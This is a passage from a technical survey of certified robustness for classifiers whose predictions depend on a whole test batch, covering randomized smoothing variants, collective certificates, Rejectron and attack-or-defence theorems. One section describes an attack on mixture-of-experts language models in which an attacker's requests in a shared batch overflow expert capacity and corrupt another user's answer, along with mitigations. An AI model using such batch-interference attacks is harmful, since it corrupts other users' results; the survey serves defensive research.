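*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) has the same limit. It certifies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, using information from neighbouring nodes. The method deletes links and hides nodes at random, and q is the chance that information from any malicious node reaches the target node. Because the certificate cannot grow beyond a fixed limit, extra sampling soon stops helping. In one test, 2,000 random draws were enough and took 17 seconds,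 while an earlier certificate against a weaker attacker took up to 25 minutes.

### Added inputs and replaced inputs

The factor of two in 2q arises because the attacker replaces honest companions with malicious ones. In the worst case, the honest companions would all have favoured class A, and their replacements all favour class B. An attacker who only adds inputs can do less damage.

Suppose the defender sees 99 possible companions and wants to know whether removing any five of them would change the prediction. A draw that misses those five is equivalent to a draw from the other 94, the honest pool. Let q be the probability that a draw includes at least one of the five. The observed probabilities are then a mixture, with weight 1 − q on the honest pool's probabilities and weight q on probabilities that could be anything. If the observed gap p_A − p_B exceeds q, class A must also lead in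 the honest pool. With five malicious inputs, the top class then needs a probability above 0.71 instead of 0.92.

This weaker requirement is enough when the question is whether some users' inputs changed another user's result. It does not cover a fixed-size batch, where each malicious input takes the place of an honest one.

### Voting among messages from other agents

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents the closest published method for use at prediction time. It applies to groups of cooperating agents that exchange messages, such as drones. Each agent combines its own observation with small subsets of the messages it receives, chooses an action for each subset, and takes the majority choice, or the median for continuous actions such as a steering angle. The attacker can rewrite fewer than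 half of the messages in any way.

Suppose an agent receives eight messages, two of them malicious, and considers every pair. Of the 28 pairs, 15 contain only honest messages and 13 do not. If all 15 honest pairs lead to the same action, that action wins the vote. If the agent takes the median instead, the result stays within the range of the honest pairs' outputs because those pairs are a majority.

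The guarantee for the median is weaker than a certificate for a class, because it only limits the action to a range, within which the action may still change. Sun and colleagues also define the vote over every subset instead of a random sample, which avoids a small chance of error at each of many successive steps. A defender who draws ten companions from a pool of 99 would have to sample the subsets, because there are about 16 trillion of them.

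### Protecting the target input as well

The certificate for random companions assumes that the attacker does not change the target input. Adding Gaussian noise to the target removes this assumption. The combined certificate below also appears to be unpublished for test batches.

Suppose that the attacker changes the target by at most r in the ℓ2 norm and replaces k companions. The noise is independent of the companion draw. Before the companions change, their random selection is simply part of a random base classifier, so the smoothing theorem guarantees that class A keeps a probability of at least

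Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

Replacing the companions then lowers this by at most q. Class A still has more than half of the probability if

r < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(½ + q))

which requires p_A to exceed ½ + q.

This bound is slightly pessimistic because it treats the two losses separately. A draw with a malicious companion can lose its whole contribution to class A only once, whether or not the target also changes. Let a be the probability of class A among draws without a malicious companion. Even if all other draws originally returned A, a must be at least (p_A − q)/(1 − q). Applying the smoothing theorem only to the clean draws, and assuming that the rest all fail, gives

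r < σ(Φ⁻¹((p_A − q)/(1 − q)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − q))))

The table uses N = 99, s = 10, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99.

| Malicious companions | q | Radius, simple bound | Radius, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.54 | none | none |

Per-input smoothing does not use the other inputs in the batch, so its radius does not depend on how many of them are malicious. The radius is 0.51 when the top class's probability, p_A, is 0.85. When five might be malicious, using the other inputs is justified only if it raises p_A to 0.99 at the same noise level.

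The tighter bound has the same form as a result for a different setting by Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds Gaussian noise to randomly selected parts of an input, such as individual pixels. The attacker can change a limited number of parts, and the combined change must stay within an ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10, with three altered pixels and a budget of 0.35, the method balanced accuracy and certified accuracy better than adding noise to every pixel or hiding random pixels.

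A defender could apply this method to a batch by treating each input as a part. But the certificate holds only if all the altered inputs are selected for noise together in more than half of the draws. If 16 inputs may change, the defender must select each one with a probability of at least 0.96. Almost the whole batch would then be noisy, as in joint smoothing, and the method would still not protect against outright replacement.

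### Certifying steps that depend on one another

Many defences that use a batch work in stages, such as calculating statistics and then classifying. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) shows how to certify a sequence of noisy steps in which each step can depend on the results of earlier ones. The published method, ARS, processes one image at a time.

ARS uses the curve from f-differential privacy. Suppose that a test for changes to the input raises a false alarm with probability α. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ hides a change of size r, the test must miss the change with probability at least

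G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where μ = r/σ

With μ = 1, for example, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% misses at least 74% of changes.

A classifier can serve as such a test if any answer other than class A counts as an alarm. The false-alarm rate on the original image is then 1 − p_A. The classifier must therefore still return A on the attacked image with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ), which is the bound from ordinary smoothing.

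The advantage of this approach is its rule for combining steps. Two steps with limits μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined limit of √(μ₁² + μ₂²), even if the defender designs the second step after seeing the output of the first. For steps with noise levels σ₁, …, σ_m, the certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_m²))

Two steps with noise of 0.707 therefore give the same radius as one step with noise of 0.5, for the same class probabilities. Averaging two independent copies with noise of 0.707 also gives noise of 0.5, so letting the second step depend on the first does not reduce the radius. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues note that *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2022), which adapts the noise level to each image, has no sound end-to-end analysis, except in a version that must store every example.

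### What adaptive smoothing achieves on images

Lyu and colleagues use two steps against ℓ∞ attacks. The first step adds noise to the image, and a network uses the noisy image to predict a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds noise to the masked image. The final classifier combines both noisy images.

Masking allows the second step to use less noise. An attacker who can change each of d values by r can change the whole image by r√d in the ℓ2 norm. If the mask removes three quarters of the values, the masked image can change by only half as much, so half the noise gives the same protection. This doesn't help against an ℓ2 attacker, who can concentrate the whole change on the values that remain.

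The benefit of ARS depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. In one test, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images at random along the edges of larger background pictures. When the full images were 96 × 96 pixels and σ = 1, ARS reached 56.3% accuracy without an attack, compared with 33.8% for ordinary smoothing and 41.3% for the best alternative. With no added background and σ = 0.5, ARS reached 64.0%, slightly below the 64.8% reached by using the same mask for every image. These tests used 200 images.

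The task on photographs of faces was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one step on the 0–255 scale, ARS raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3%. The gains on ImageNet were much smaller, for example from 21.7% to 23.1% at a radius of 0.005. ARS took 26 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

### The diffusion-based successor

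*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a 2025 workshop paper by Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, applies the same idea to many more steps. Its method, ADDS, modifies diffusion denoised smoothing to start from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the image. At each step, the generative model predicts a clean image, moves this prediction slightly towards the real image, and adds fresh noise. Each step reveals a little about the real image, so it can count as one noisy step.

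The model sets the amount of noise as it runs, so the defender cannot know in advance how much budget each step will use. ADDS therefore fixes a total budget and subtracts the amount each step uses. Once the budget runs out, the process continues without using the real image again.

The table gives the share of 250 ImageNet images certified at radius 0, meaning the smoothed classifier was correct with high statistical confidence. DensePure is an earlier method that removes the noise in several steps.

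| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, majority of five | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| ADDS, majority of five | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| ADDS, one final denoising step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

ADDS beat DensePure by only three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0, which could easily be chance. The published algorithm starts with a budget of 1/σ, although the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal only at σ = 1. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used 1/σ, ADDS received more information about each image at the higher noise levels than the certificate allows.

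### Applying adaptive smoothing across inputs

To use ARS on a batch, the defender would have to limit how much any one input can affect each step. The following construction appears to be unpublished. Let each of n companions contribute a list of features, and scale down any list whose norm exceeds B. Replacing k companions can then move the average by at most 2kB/n, however strange the new ones are. The defender adds noise σ₁ to this average and noise σ₂ to the target image, and gives the classifier only these two noisy results. By the ARS rule, the prediction survives k replacements and a change of r to the target if

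(2kB/(nσ₁))² + (r/σ₂)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)²

With n = 200, k = 20, B = 1 and σ₁ = 0.2, the first term is 1. If σ₂ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the target can change by up to 1.05, compared with 1.16 if the companions are trusted.

It is hard to keep the average useful after adding the noise. If the average has 64 features, noise of 0.2 on each has a total norm of about 1.6, while the average has a norm of at most 1. If the malicious share fell from 10% to 1%, a tenth of the noise would be enough. This approach therefore suits large batches with few malicious inputs and a short list of statistics.

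The same method could in principle certify a network that normalises with the test batch in every layer, whereas the theorem about median normalisation covers only one layer. With ARS, the honest images' activations in later layers can depend on the attacker only through earlier noisy statistics, which the rule for combining steps already takes into account. But each layer adds to the attacker's total possible influence, so for the same guarantee, each layer in a 50-layer network would need about seven times as much noise as a single layer would on its own.

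Lyu and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD could help to analyse defences that optimise at test time. If a defence trains on the test batch, each test input would take the place of a training record. Suppose that the defence takes ten update steps on 200 images and clips each image's gradient to norm B. To keep μ at 1 when one image is replaced, it must add noise with a standard deviation of about 6.3B to every parameter at each step. With 10,000 parameters, the noise typically has a norm of about 630B, while the 200 gradients add up to at most 200B. Such a defence would need to update far fewer parameters or use a much larger batch.

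### One attack against many predictions

So far, each certificate has covered one prediction. A collective certificate can guarantee more, because the attacker must use the same altered batch against all the predictions. Suppose an attacker can make ten changes, and breaking any one of five predictions takes four changes in its own part of the input. The attacker can break any single prediction, but if the five parts do not overlap, one attack can break at most two, so at least three stay unchanged.

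In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) use this idea for networks that classify every node in a graph. In a two-layer network, a node's prediction depends only on nodes at most two links away. Let b_j be the number of changes at node j, and let c_i be the smallest number of changes at which the ordinary certificate for prediction i fails. The attacker can break prediction i only if the sum of b_j over the nodes in its neighbourhood is at least c_i. A linear program finds the largest number of predictions that the attacker could break with a given total budget of changes.

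An exact solution would require whole numbers of changes and broken predictions. Allowing fractions makes the calculation much faster, and the result is still valid because fractions give the attacker more options. On Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 nodes, this faster calculation took 0.29 seconds on average.

The collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius on Citeseer from 7.18 to 351.73 deleted attributes. This average weights each attack budget by the share of predictions that remain certified at that budget. An attacker has to spread the deletions across the graph to break many predictions, so the average does not mean that a typical prediction survives 351 deletions in its own neighbourhood.

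### Why a fully mixed batch gains nothing

If every output depends on the whole batch, the attacker does not have to divide the perturbation budget among the outputs. Joint smoothing gives each output a radius in the same space of possible batches, so an output's certificate fails once the combined change exceeds its radius, wherever the change occurs. Certifying the predictions together against one shared attack therefore guarantees the same number of them as certifying each one separately.

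*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) deals with models in which each output depends on the whole input but mainly on one part of it. Its method adds little noise to that part and more noise to the rest. An attacker must then use more of the perturbation budget to affect the output through the noisier parts.

A defender could apply this to a batch by adding noise of 0.5 to the target and 2.0 to every companion. With p_A = 0.99, prediction i is then safe while

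‖δ_i‖²/0.5² + Σ_{j≠i} ‖δ_j‖²/2² < 5.41

Suppose a batch has 100 inputs and the attacker's combined change has a norm of at most 3, so the squared norms of the changes to individual inputs add up to at most 9. If the attacker uses the whole budget, breaking prediction i requires ‖δ_i‖² to be at least 0.84, so the attacker can break at most ten predictions. The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming p_A is 0.99 for every output.

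| Method | Noise on own input | Noise on companions | Predictions guaranteed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint smoothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 of 100 |
| Localised smoothing | 0.5 | 2.0 | 90 of 100 |
| Per-input smoothing | 0.5 | not used | 94 of 100 |

Per-input smoothing does better because each output depends on a single input. An attacker has to make a squared change of about 1.35 to an input to change its prediction, so the budget is enough to change only six predictions. Localised smoothing could still do better if the companions raised p_A enough despite their heavy noise.

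Localised smoothing also needs separate noisy copies for each noise pattern, which means 100 sets in this example. The same problem appeared when Schuchardt and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. They divided each image into 15 regions with different noise patterns. With equal numbers of copies per pixel, localised smoothing gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness for the more accurate models. When ordinary smoothing used the same total number of copies, it was better over most of the range. Localised smoothing did better on Citeseer, where it needed only five patterns and raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points in some cases.

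### When requests compete for capacity

Inputs can also affect one another in large language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Some versions limit how much text each expert can process per batch. When an expert reaches its limit, the model skips it for further text or sends that text to another expert. One user's request can therefore change the answer to another user's request in the same batch.

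Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated this in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*. In their proof of concept, the attacker supplied all the other requests in the batch and made the model get a simple sum wrong. The model they used, Mixtral-8×7B, has no capacity limit by default, so they had to add one, and the attack failed when the limit was high. They left open whether such attacks threaten deployed systems.

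One mitigation they propose is randomising the order of requests in each batch, because the model fills the experts' places in sequence and the last request is the most exposed. They also suggest running sensitive requests twice in different orders and investigating if the answers differ significantly. Their attack failed against random ordering, but they state that the proposed mitigations offer no guarantee. The attack used a simple random search, and a stronger attack might succeed.

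Randomly ordering a batch doesn't change which requests are in it, so the certificate for random companions does not apply. A service could get a guarantee by also choosing at random which requests share a batch. Suppose it draws seven companions from a queue of 1,000 other requests, ten of which are malicious. The chance of drawing at least one malicious request is about 7%, so the attacker can change the probability of any answer by at most about 7 percentage points. An attacker who can flood the queue would raise this figure, and waiting for a long queue to form would delay every answer. Removing the capacity limit stops requests from displacing one another, but wastes computation and memory.

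## What can be proved if the defender may reject inputs after seeing the whole batch?

A defender who may reject inputs after seeing the whole batch can limit errors even if the attacker replaces test inputs with anything they like. The Rejectron algorithm does this while rejecting few natural inputs, provided that the correct labels follow a rule simple enough to learn from the available data. Its guarantee limits the number of errors in the batch but does not protect any particular input. Related theoretical work shows that every classification task has either a defence or a single attack that fools every defender with limited computing power, if the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing power.

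### Arbitrary changes, with a right to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues study two-class problems in which an unknown function f gives each input its correct label. The defender knows a class C of functions that contains f, such as all intervals on a line, where inputs inside the interval are positive. The game has four steps:

1. The defender receives n labelled training inputs, drawn independently from a natural distribution P, and fits a classifier h.
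2. Nature draws n test inputs from P.
3. The attacker, who knows f, h, all the inputs and the defender's algorithm, replaces as many test inputs as they like.
4. The defender sees the altered batch without labels and decides which inputs to accept. The classifier h labels those.

The error rate is the share of the altered batch that the defender accepts and misclassifies. The natural rejection rate is the share of the original test inputs, before the attack, that the defender's final rule would reject.

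Rejections have to be counted on the original inputs because rejections of altered inputs have no useful limit. If the attacker replaces the whole batch with images unlike the training data, the defender should reject all of it. The natural rejection rate still limits the harm to honest users. If that rate is 2% and the attacker replaces 30% of the inputs, the defender rejects at most 32% of the batch, and the unaltered inputs it rejects make up at most 2% of the batch.

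### How Rejectron works

Rejectron starts by accepting every test input. In each round, it looks for a challenger, a function c in C that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted. The training data cannot show whether h or c is right, so Rejectron rejects every input on which they disagree. It stops when no challenger disagrees with h on more than a chosen share τ of the batch.

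More precisely, each challenger gets the score

score(c) = D_test(c) − (n + 1) D_train(c)

where D_test is the number of accepted test inputs on which c and h disagree, divided by n, and D_train is the share of training inputs on which they disagree. A single disagreement on the training data costs (n + 1)/n, which is more than D_test can ever gain, so the winning challenger always agrees with h on all the training inputs.

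Suppose C contains all intervals on a line, including the empty one, and that the ten training inputs are 1, 2, …, 10, all negative. The classifier h then labels everything negative. The altered test batch has four inputs close to 4.5, three close to 7.5, and one each at 1.5, 2.5 and 9.5. Let τ be 0.2.

| Round | Best challenger | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive only around 4.5 | 0.4 | Reject the inputs around 4.5 |
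| 2 | Positive only around 7.5 | 0.3 | Reject the inputs around 7.5 |
| 3 | Positive only around 1.5, 2.5 or 9.5 | 0.1 | Stop |

The defender labels the remaining three inputs negative. The true interval contains no training input, so it lies in a single gap between training inputs or outside their range, and can include at most one of the three. The error rate is therefore at most 10%.

The defender can find the challenger with a standard learning routine. It builds an artificial dataset that contains each training input n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each accepted test input once with the opposite label. The function in C that makes the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score. The defender rejects more than a fraction τ of the batch in each round, so there are fewer than 1/τ rounds.

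### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class C. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in C can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With probability at least 1 − β, the error rate and the natural rejection rate are both at most

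τ* = √((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/β)

if the defender runs Rejectron with τ = τ*. The table gives the limit for β = 0.01.

| VC dimension | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 54% | 6.5% |

The error limit follows from Rejectron's stopping rule. Both f and h fit all the training data, so f is itself a possible challenger, and its score is exactly the current error rate. Rejectron stops only when every score is at most τ, so the final error rate is certain to be at most τ, whatever the attacker submits.

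The limit on natural rejections relies on the training inputs and the original test inputs coming from the same distribution, so they can be treated as 2n inputs drawn together and then split at random into two halves. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so any of the 2n inputs that fall in its rejection region must all be in the test half. If a particular region contains s of the inputs, the chance of this is at most 2⁻ˢ, which is below one in a thousand for s = 10.

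The attacker influences which region Rejectron chooses, so the proof has to cover all possible regions at once. Functions in C can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways. A region depends on h and at most 1/τ challengers, which leaves at most (2n)^(2d/τ) regions that differ on these inputs. Multiplying this number by the probability for one region shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, the natural rejection rate is at most

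(1/n)((2d/τ) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/β))

Setting τ = τ* makes this at most τ* as well. Other values of τ trade errors for rejections. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, lowering the error limit from 20% to 1% raises the rejection limit from 2.9% to 57%.

### How restrictive are the assumptions?

The guarantee is hard to apply to neural networks, whose VC dimension typically grows with the number of weights. A class with a VC dimension of one million would need about 6.7 billion training inputs, and as many test inputs, to lower both limits to 10%.

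The guarantee also assumes that some function in C is always right. If the best function errs on a share η of both natural and altered inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an average sum of error and rejection rates below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. A version of Rejectron that penalises disagreement on training data less heavily has a guarantee for this case if the defender knows η. For η = 1%, its upper bounds are about 30% for errors and 57% for rejections, even with unlimited data.

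The labelling rule must also stay the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data under-represent some groups of people, because most of the rejected inputs could come from those groups.

### Where probability enters

Rejectron is deterministic if its learning routine always returns the same function for the same data. An attacker can therefore work out exactly which inputs it would reject from any batch they might submit. The guarantee still holds, because it covers every possible altered batch at once.

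The probability 1 − β is taken only over the draws of the training inputs and the original test inputs, so Rejectron is a batch-level defence whose randomness comes entirely from the data. In randomised smoothing, the probability comes from noise that the defender adds, and the certificate holds without any assumption about where the input came from.

### Why one input at a time is not enough

A rule that decides on each input separately must fix which inputs it accepts before the attack, so the spammer described earlier can cause a 100% error rate by submitting copies of a single input that the rule accepts and the classifier mislabels.

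The interval example shows why the defender cannot reject all doubtful inputs. When every training input is negative, the true interval could lie in any gap between them. A per-input rule that rejects inputs in these gaps would reject almost every natural input, while one that accepts them would leave the true interval open to attack. Rejectron can accept inputs in most of the gaps because it uses the whole test batch to find the gaps that contain suspiciously many test inputs.

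Small batches limit even the best algorithm. In the lower-bound proof, C contains the functions that label exactly d whole numbers as 1 and all others as 0. The attacker takes about √(md) of the m original test inputs, all with label 0 and none in the training data, adds d/2 unseen numbers with label 1, and repeats each of these inputs equally often until the batch is nearly full. The defender cannot tell which inputs have which label, so it gains nothing by treating them differently.

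With d = 4 and m = 400, the attacker uses nine copies each of 40 zeros and two ones. If the defender accepts them all as zeros, 18 of the 400 predictions are wrong, an error rate of 4.5%. If the defender rejects them all, the natural rejection rate is 10%. With m = 16, the same attack forces an error rate of 12.5% or a natural rejection rate of 50%.

In general, an attacker can force the sum of the two rates to be at least a constant times √(d/min(m, n)), so extra training data cannot make up for a small batch, or the reverse. Ordinary learning without an attacker needs far less data because its error falls roughly in proportion to d/n.

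Some classes do not need a batch. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, describe a per-input rule that flags an input if the training data are consistent with either label for it. For threshold functions, which label every number above some cut-off as 1, the rule flags only inputs between the largest training example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. It therefore flags few natural inputs, yet it catches every input that the classifier gets wrong, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. In the all-negative interval example, the rule would flag nearly everything.

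### A limit on errors is not a certificate for one input

With d = 2 and n = 10,000, Rejectron's guarantee allows up to 762 accepted errors, and the attacker may choose which inputs they fall on. They could all be copies of the same harmful image, or all affect one user. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out an attack that needs only one success.

Honest users have a similar problem. In the interval example, an attacker can make the defender reject an honest input at 4.5 by surrounding it with malicious ones. The guarantee limits how many honest inputs can be rejected this way, but not which ones. Test-batch normalisation has no comparable limit on the damage to other users.

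| | Rejectron | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Any change to any number of test inputs | A change of limited ℓ2 norm to the certified input |
| What the guarantee limits | Accepted errors and natural rejections across the batch | Whether one prediction can change |
| Is the accepted answer correct? | Yes, except for a limited share of the batch | Not guaranteed |
| Main assumptions | A known, simple class contains f, and training and original test inputs come from the same distribution | The defender adds fresh noise from a known distribution |

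The choice depends on how much harm a failure would do. A platform that removes spam can tolerate a known share of errors and would benefit from protection against unlimited changes to inputs, but a system that makes one high-stakes decision needs a guarantee for that decision.

### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. For the attack, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. They mixed these 24,000 copies with 24,000 natural letters.

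The simplified method is based on URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that selects which inputs to reject without using labels. URejectron searches for pairs of functions that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. The experiment used only one round and replaced this search with a model trained to distinguish training images from test images. The defender then rejected the images that this model most confidently identified as test images. Natural letters are hard to tell apart because they occur in both sets, but thousands of near-copies are easy to detect.

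With a suitable threshold, the method rejected few natural letters and made few errors on the letters it accepted. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides separately for each image whether to reject it, rejected 24.04% of the adversarial test set and had an error rate of 76.78%. Half of that set was natural, so an error rate this high probably covers only the near-copies. In a test without an attacker, where half the images were upper-case letters, SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.81%.

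The attack was easy to detect because it used only eight original mistakes. One of the classifiers, a random forest, misclassified 3.6% of natural letters, which suggests about 860 mistakes among 24,000. An attacker who copied each of those mistakes a few times would create much weaker clusters. The experiment shows the advantage of seeing the batch but does not measure robustness to an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

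### Making the search efficient

Rejectron needs few rounds, but each round can require a lot of computation. Its artificial dataset gives test inputs the opposite of their predicted labels, so usually no function in C fits all of it. Finding the best fit to such data is computationally hard in general, even for linear classifiers. URejectron needs an even more powerful learning routine because it searches over pairs of functions.

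Kalai and Kanade weakened this requirement in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) for test inputs that come from an arbitrary but fixed distribution. Their algorithm needs only a "reliable" learner, which has to cope with noise in just one of the two classes. They also proved that any efficient solution to the rejection problem gives an efficient reliable learner, so the requirement cannot be weakened further.

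### Attacks that fool every defender

Rejectron's guarantee accounts for computation only by counting calls to the learning routine. Gluch and colleagues instead limit the computing power of both the attacker and the defender, measured by the size of the circuit that performs each side's calculations. The attacker submits q inputs, with no limit on the size of the perturbations. The defender, who may use random numbers, labels each input and decides whether to flag it as suspicious. A wrong label counts as an error even if the defender flags the input.

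A transferable attack must succeed against every defender up to a given size:

- The expected share of wrong labels is at least some value c.
- The defender flags the attacker's inputs about as often as natural ones, with a difference below some value s.

An attacker can usually meet either condition alone easily. The attacker could submit natural inputs, which nobody can tell apart from other natural inputs, or strange ones that no small defender can label.

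An adversarial defence publishes an accurate classifier and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the rule's random numbers private. Against every attacker up to a given size, either the expected error stays below a limit or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. Unlike Rejectron, the defence fixes its classifier and rule before it sees the batch, and the definition sets no limit on how many natural inputs the rule flags.

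If no transferable attack exists, each attack fails against some defender, but that defender may differ from one attack to the next. This does not by itself imply that a defence exists, because a single defence must withstand all attacks.

### Either an attack or a defence

Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has an attack or a defence, or both, that succeeds when given roughly the square of its opponent's computing power. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if circuits of size √S can learn the task, then there is either an attack of size S that fools all defenders of size √S, or a defence of size S that withstands all attackers of size √S. The defence must also be large enough to run the published classifier. Which of the two exists may vary with the length of the inputs.

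The proof sets up a game between all attackers and all defenders of size about √S. The defender's payoff combines the probability of a correct label with the difference in flag rates. Each side has an almost optimal strategy that picks at random from only about √S circuits. A circuit containing all the circuits in one such strategy has size about √S × √S = S, which is why the gap is quadratic.

If the game favours the attacker, the attacker's random mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and keeps the draw from their own mixture private. A private coin toss decides whether the defender flags inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or inputs that the mixture labels differently from the published classifier. An attack that fools the published classifier must therefore also fool the mixture or change the flag rate.

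The constants are weak. If the learner's error and failure probability are both 1%, the theorem promises one of the following:

- an attack that causes at least 10% errors and changes the flag rate by less than 1 percentage point
- a defence that keeps errors below 25% or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

If the rule flags about half of all natural inputs, reducing chance variation to the size of that smallest difference would take around 100 million inputs. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what is possible than for building a defence.

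It nevertheless improves on an earlier result in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which proved that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack, a defence or a watermark. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner prove that the model is theirs. If that theorem were converted into a choice between attack and defence, it would allow the attack with 10% errors to change the flag rate by up to 80 percentage points.

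### A task with no efficient defence

Public-key encryption gives a simple example of a transferable attack. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Each natural input contains the public key, a bit y and an encrypted copy of y, and its correct label is the bit that the encrypted copy decrypts to. A classifier can label every natural input correctly by reading the unencrypted bit.

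The attacker encrypts a random bit y and puts an unrelated random bit y′ beside the ciphertext. Without breaking the encryption, no efficient defender can guess the correct label noticeably more than half the time or detect that the two bits may differ.

This is consistent with Rejectron's guarantee, which assumes a learning routine that finds the best function in the class. Here, that routine would have to recover a working secret key from the public one. For tasks of bounded VC dimension, Głuch and colleagues also prove that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power, but the defender may need much more computing power than an efficient attacker.

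### Which results extend to larger batches?

Gluch and colleagues state their theorems for a single input (q = 1). They say that the encryption attack and their results on generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers, extend to batches of any size, but they do not say this of the attack-or-defence theorem.

The difference matters because a small change in the flag rate can be obvious over a whole batch. Suppose a defender flags 10% of natural inputs and 10.9% of an attacker's inputs. For one input, this gap meets the definition of a successful attack in the example above. In a batch of 100,000 independent inputs, the defender would expect 10,000 flags without an attack and 10,900 with one. The standard deviation is about 95, so the attack would be unmistakable. The encryption attack avoids this problem because its inputs are almost perfectly indistinguishable from natural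 ones.

An attack on a larger batch always gives an attack of the same strength on a smaller one, because the attacker can submit a random subset of the larger batch. The reverse does not hold in general, so the attack-or-defence theorem does not determine what a defender can achieve by judging a whole batch together.

### Does it help to compute after seeing the input?

Gluch and colleagues show that computing after the input arrives can help a defender on generative tasks. In the task they construct, each input contains a stage of a long calculation, and a valid answer must carry that calculation further. Half the inputs are encrypted, which hides the stage they have reached. An attacker can feed a published model's answers back into it until it fails, then submit an encrypted version of the input that caused the failure. A defender who computes after receiving that input can continue the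 calculation from there. Under several cryptographic assumptions, this defence works, although no published model with comparable training compute does. When the gap is slightly less than quadratic, the same task has neither a transferable attack nor an ordinary defence.

The same separation is impossible for classification. If a defence that computes after seeing the input works, the defender can publish an ordinary classifier and move the extra computation into the flagging rule, which compares the classifier's label with the original defence's label. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two differ, at least one is wrong. The resulting defence is about as large as the original's training and prediction stages combined. The construction for generative tasks therefore gives no theoretical support to the image classifiers that learn from the test batch, most of which lost their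 advantage under adaptive attacks.
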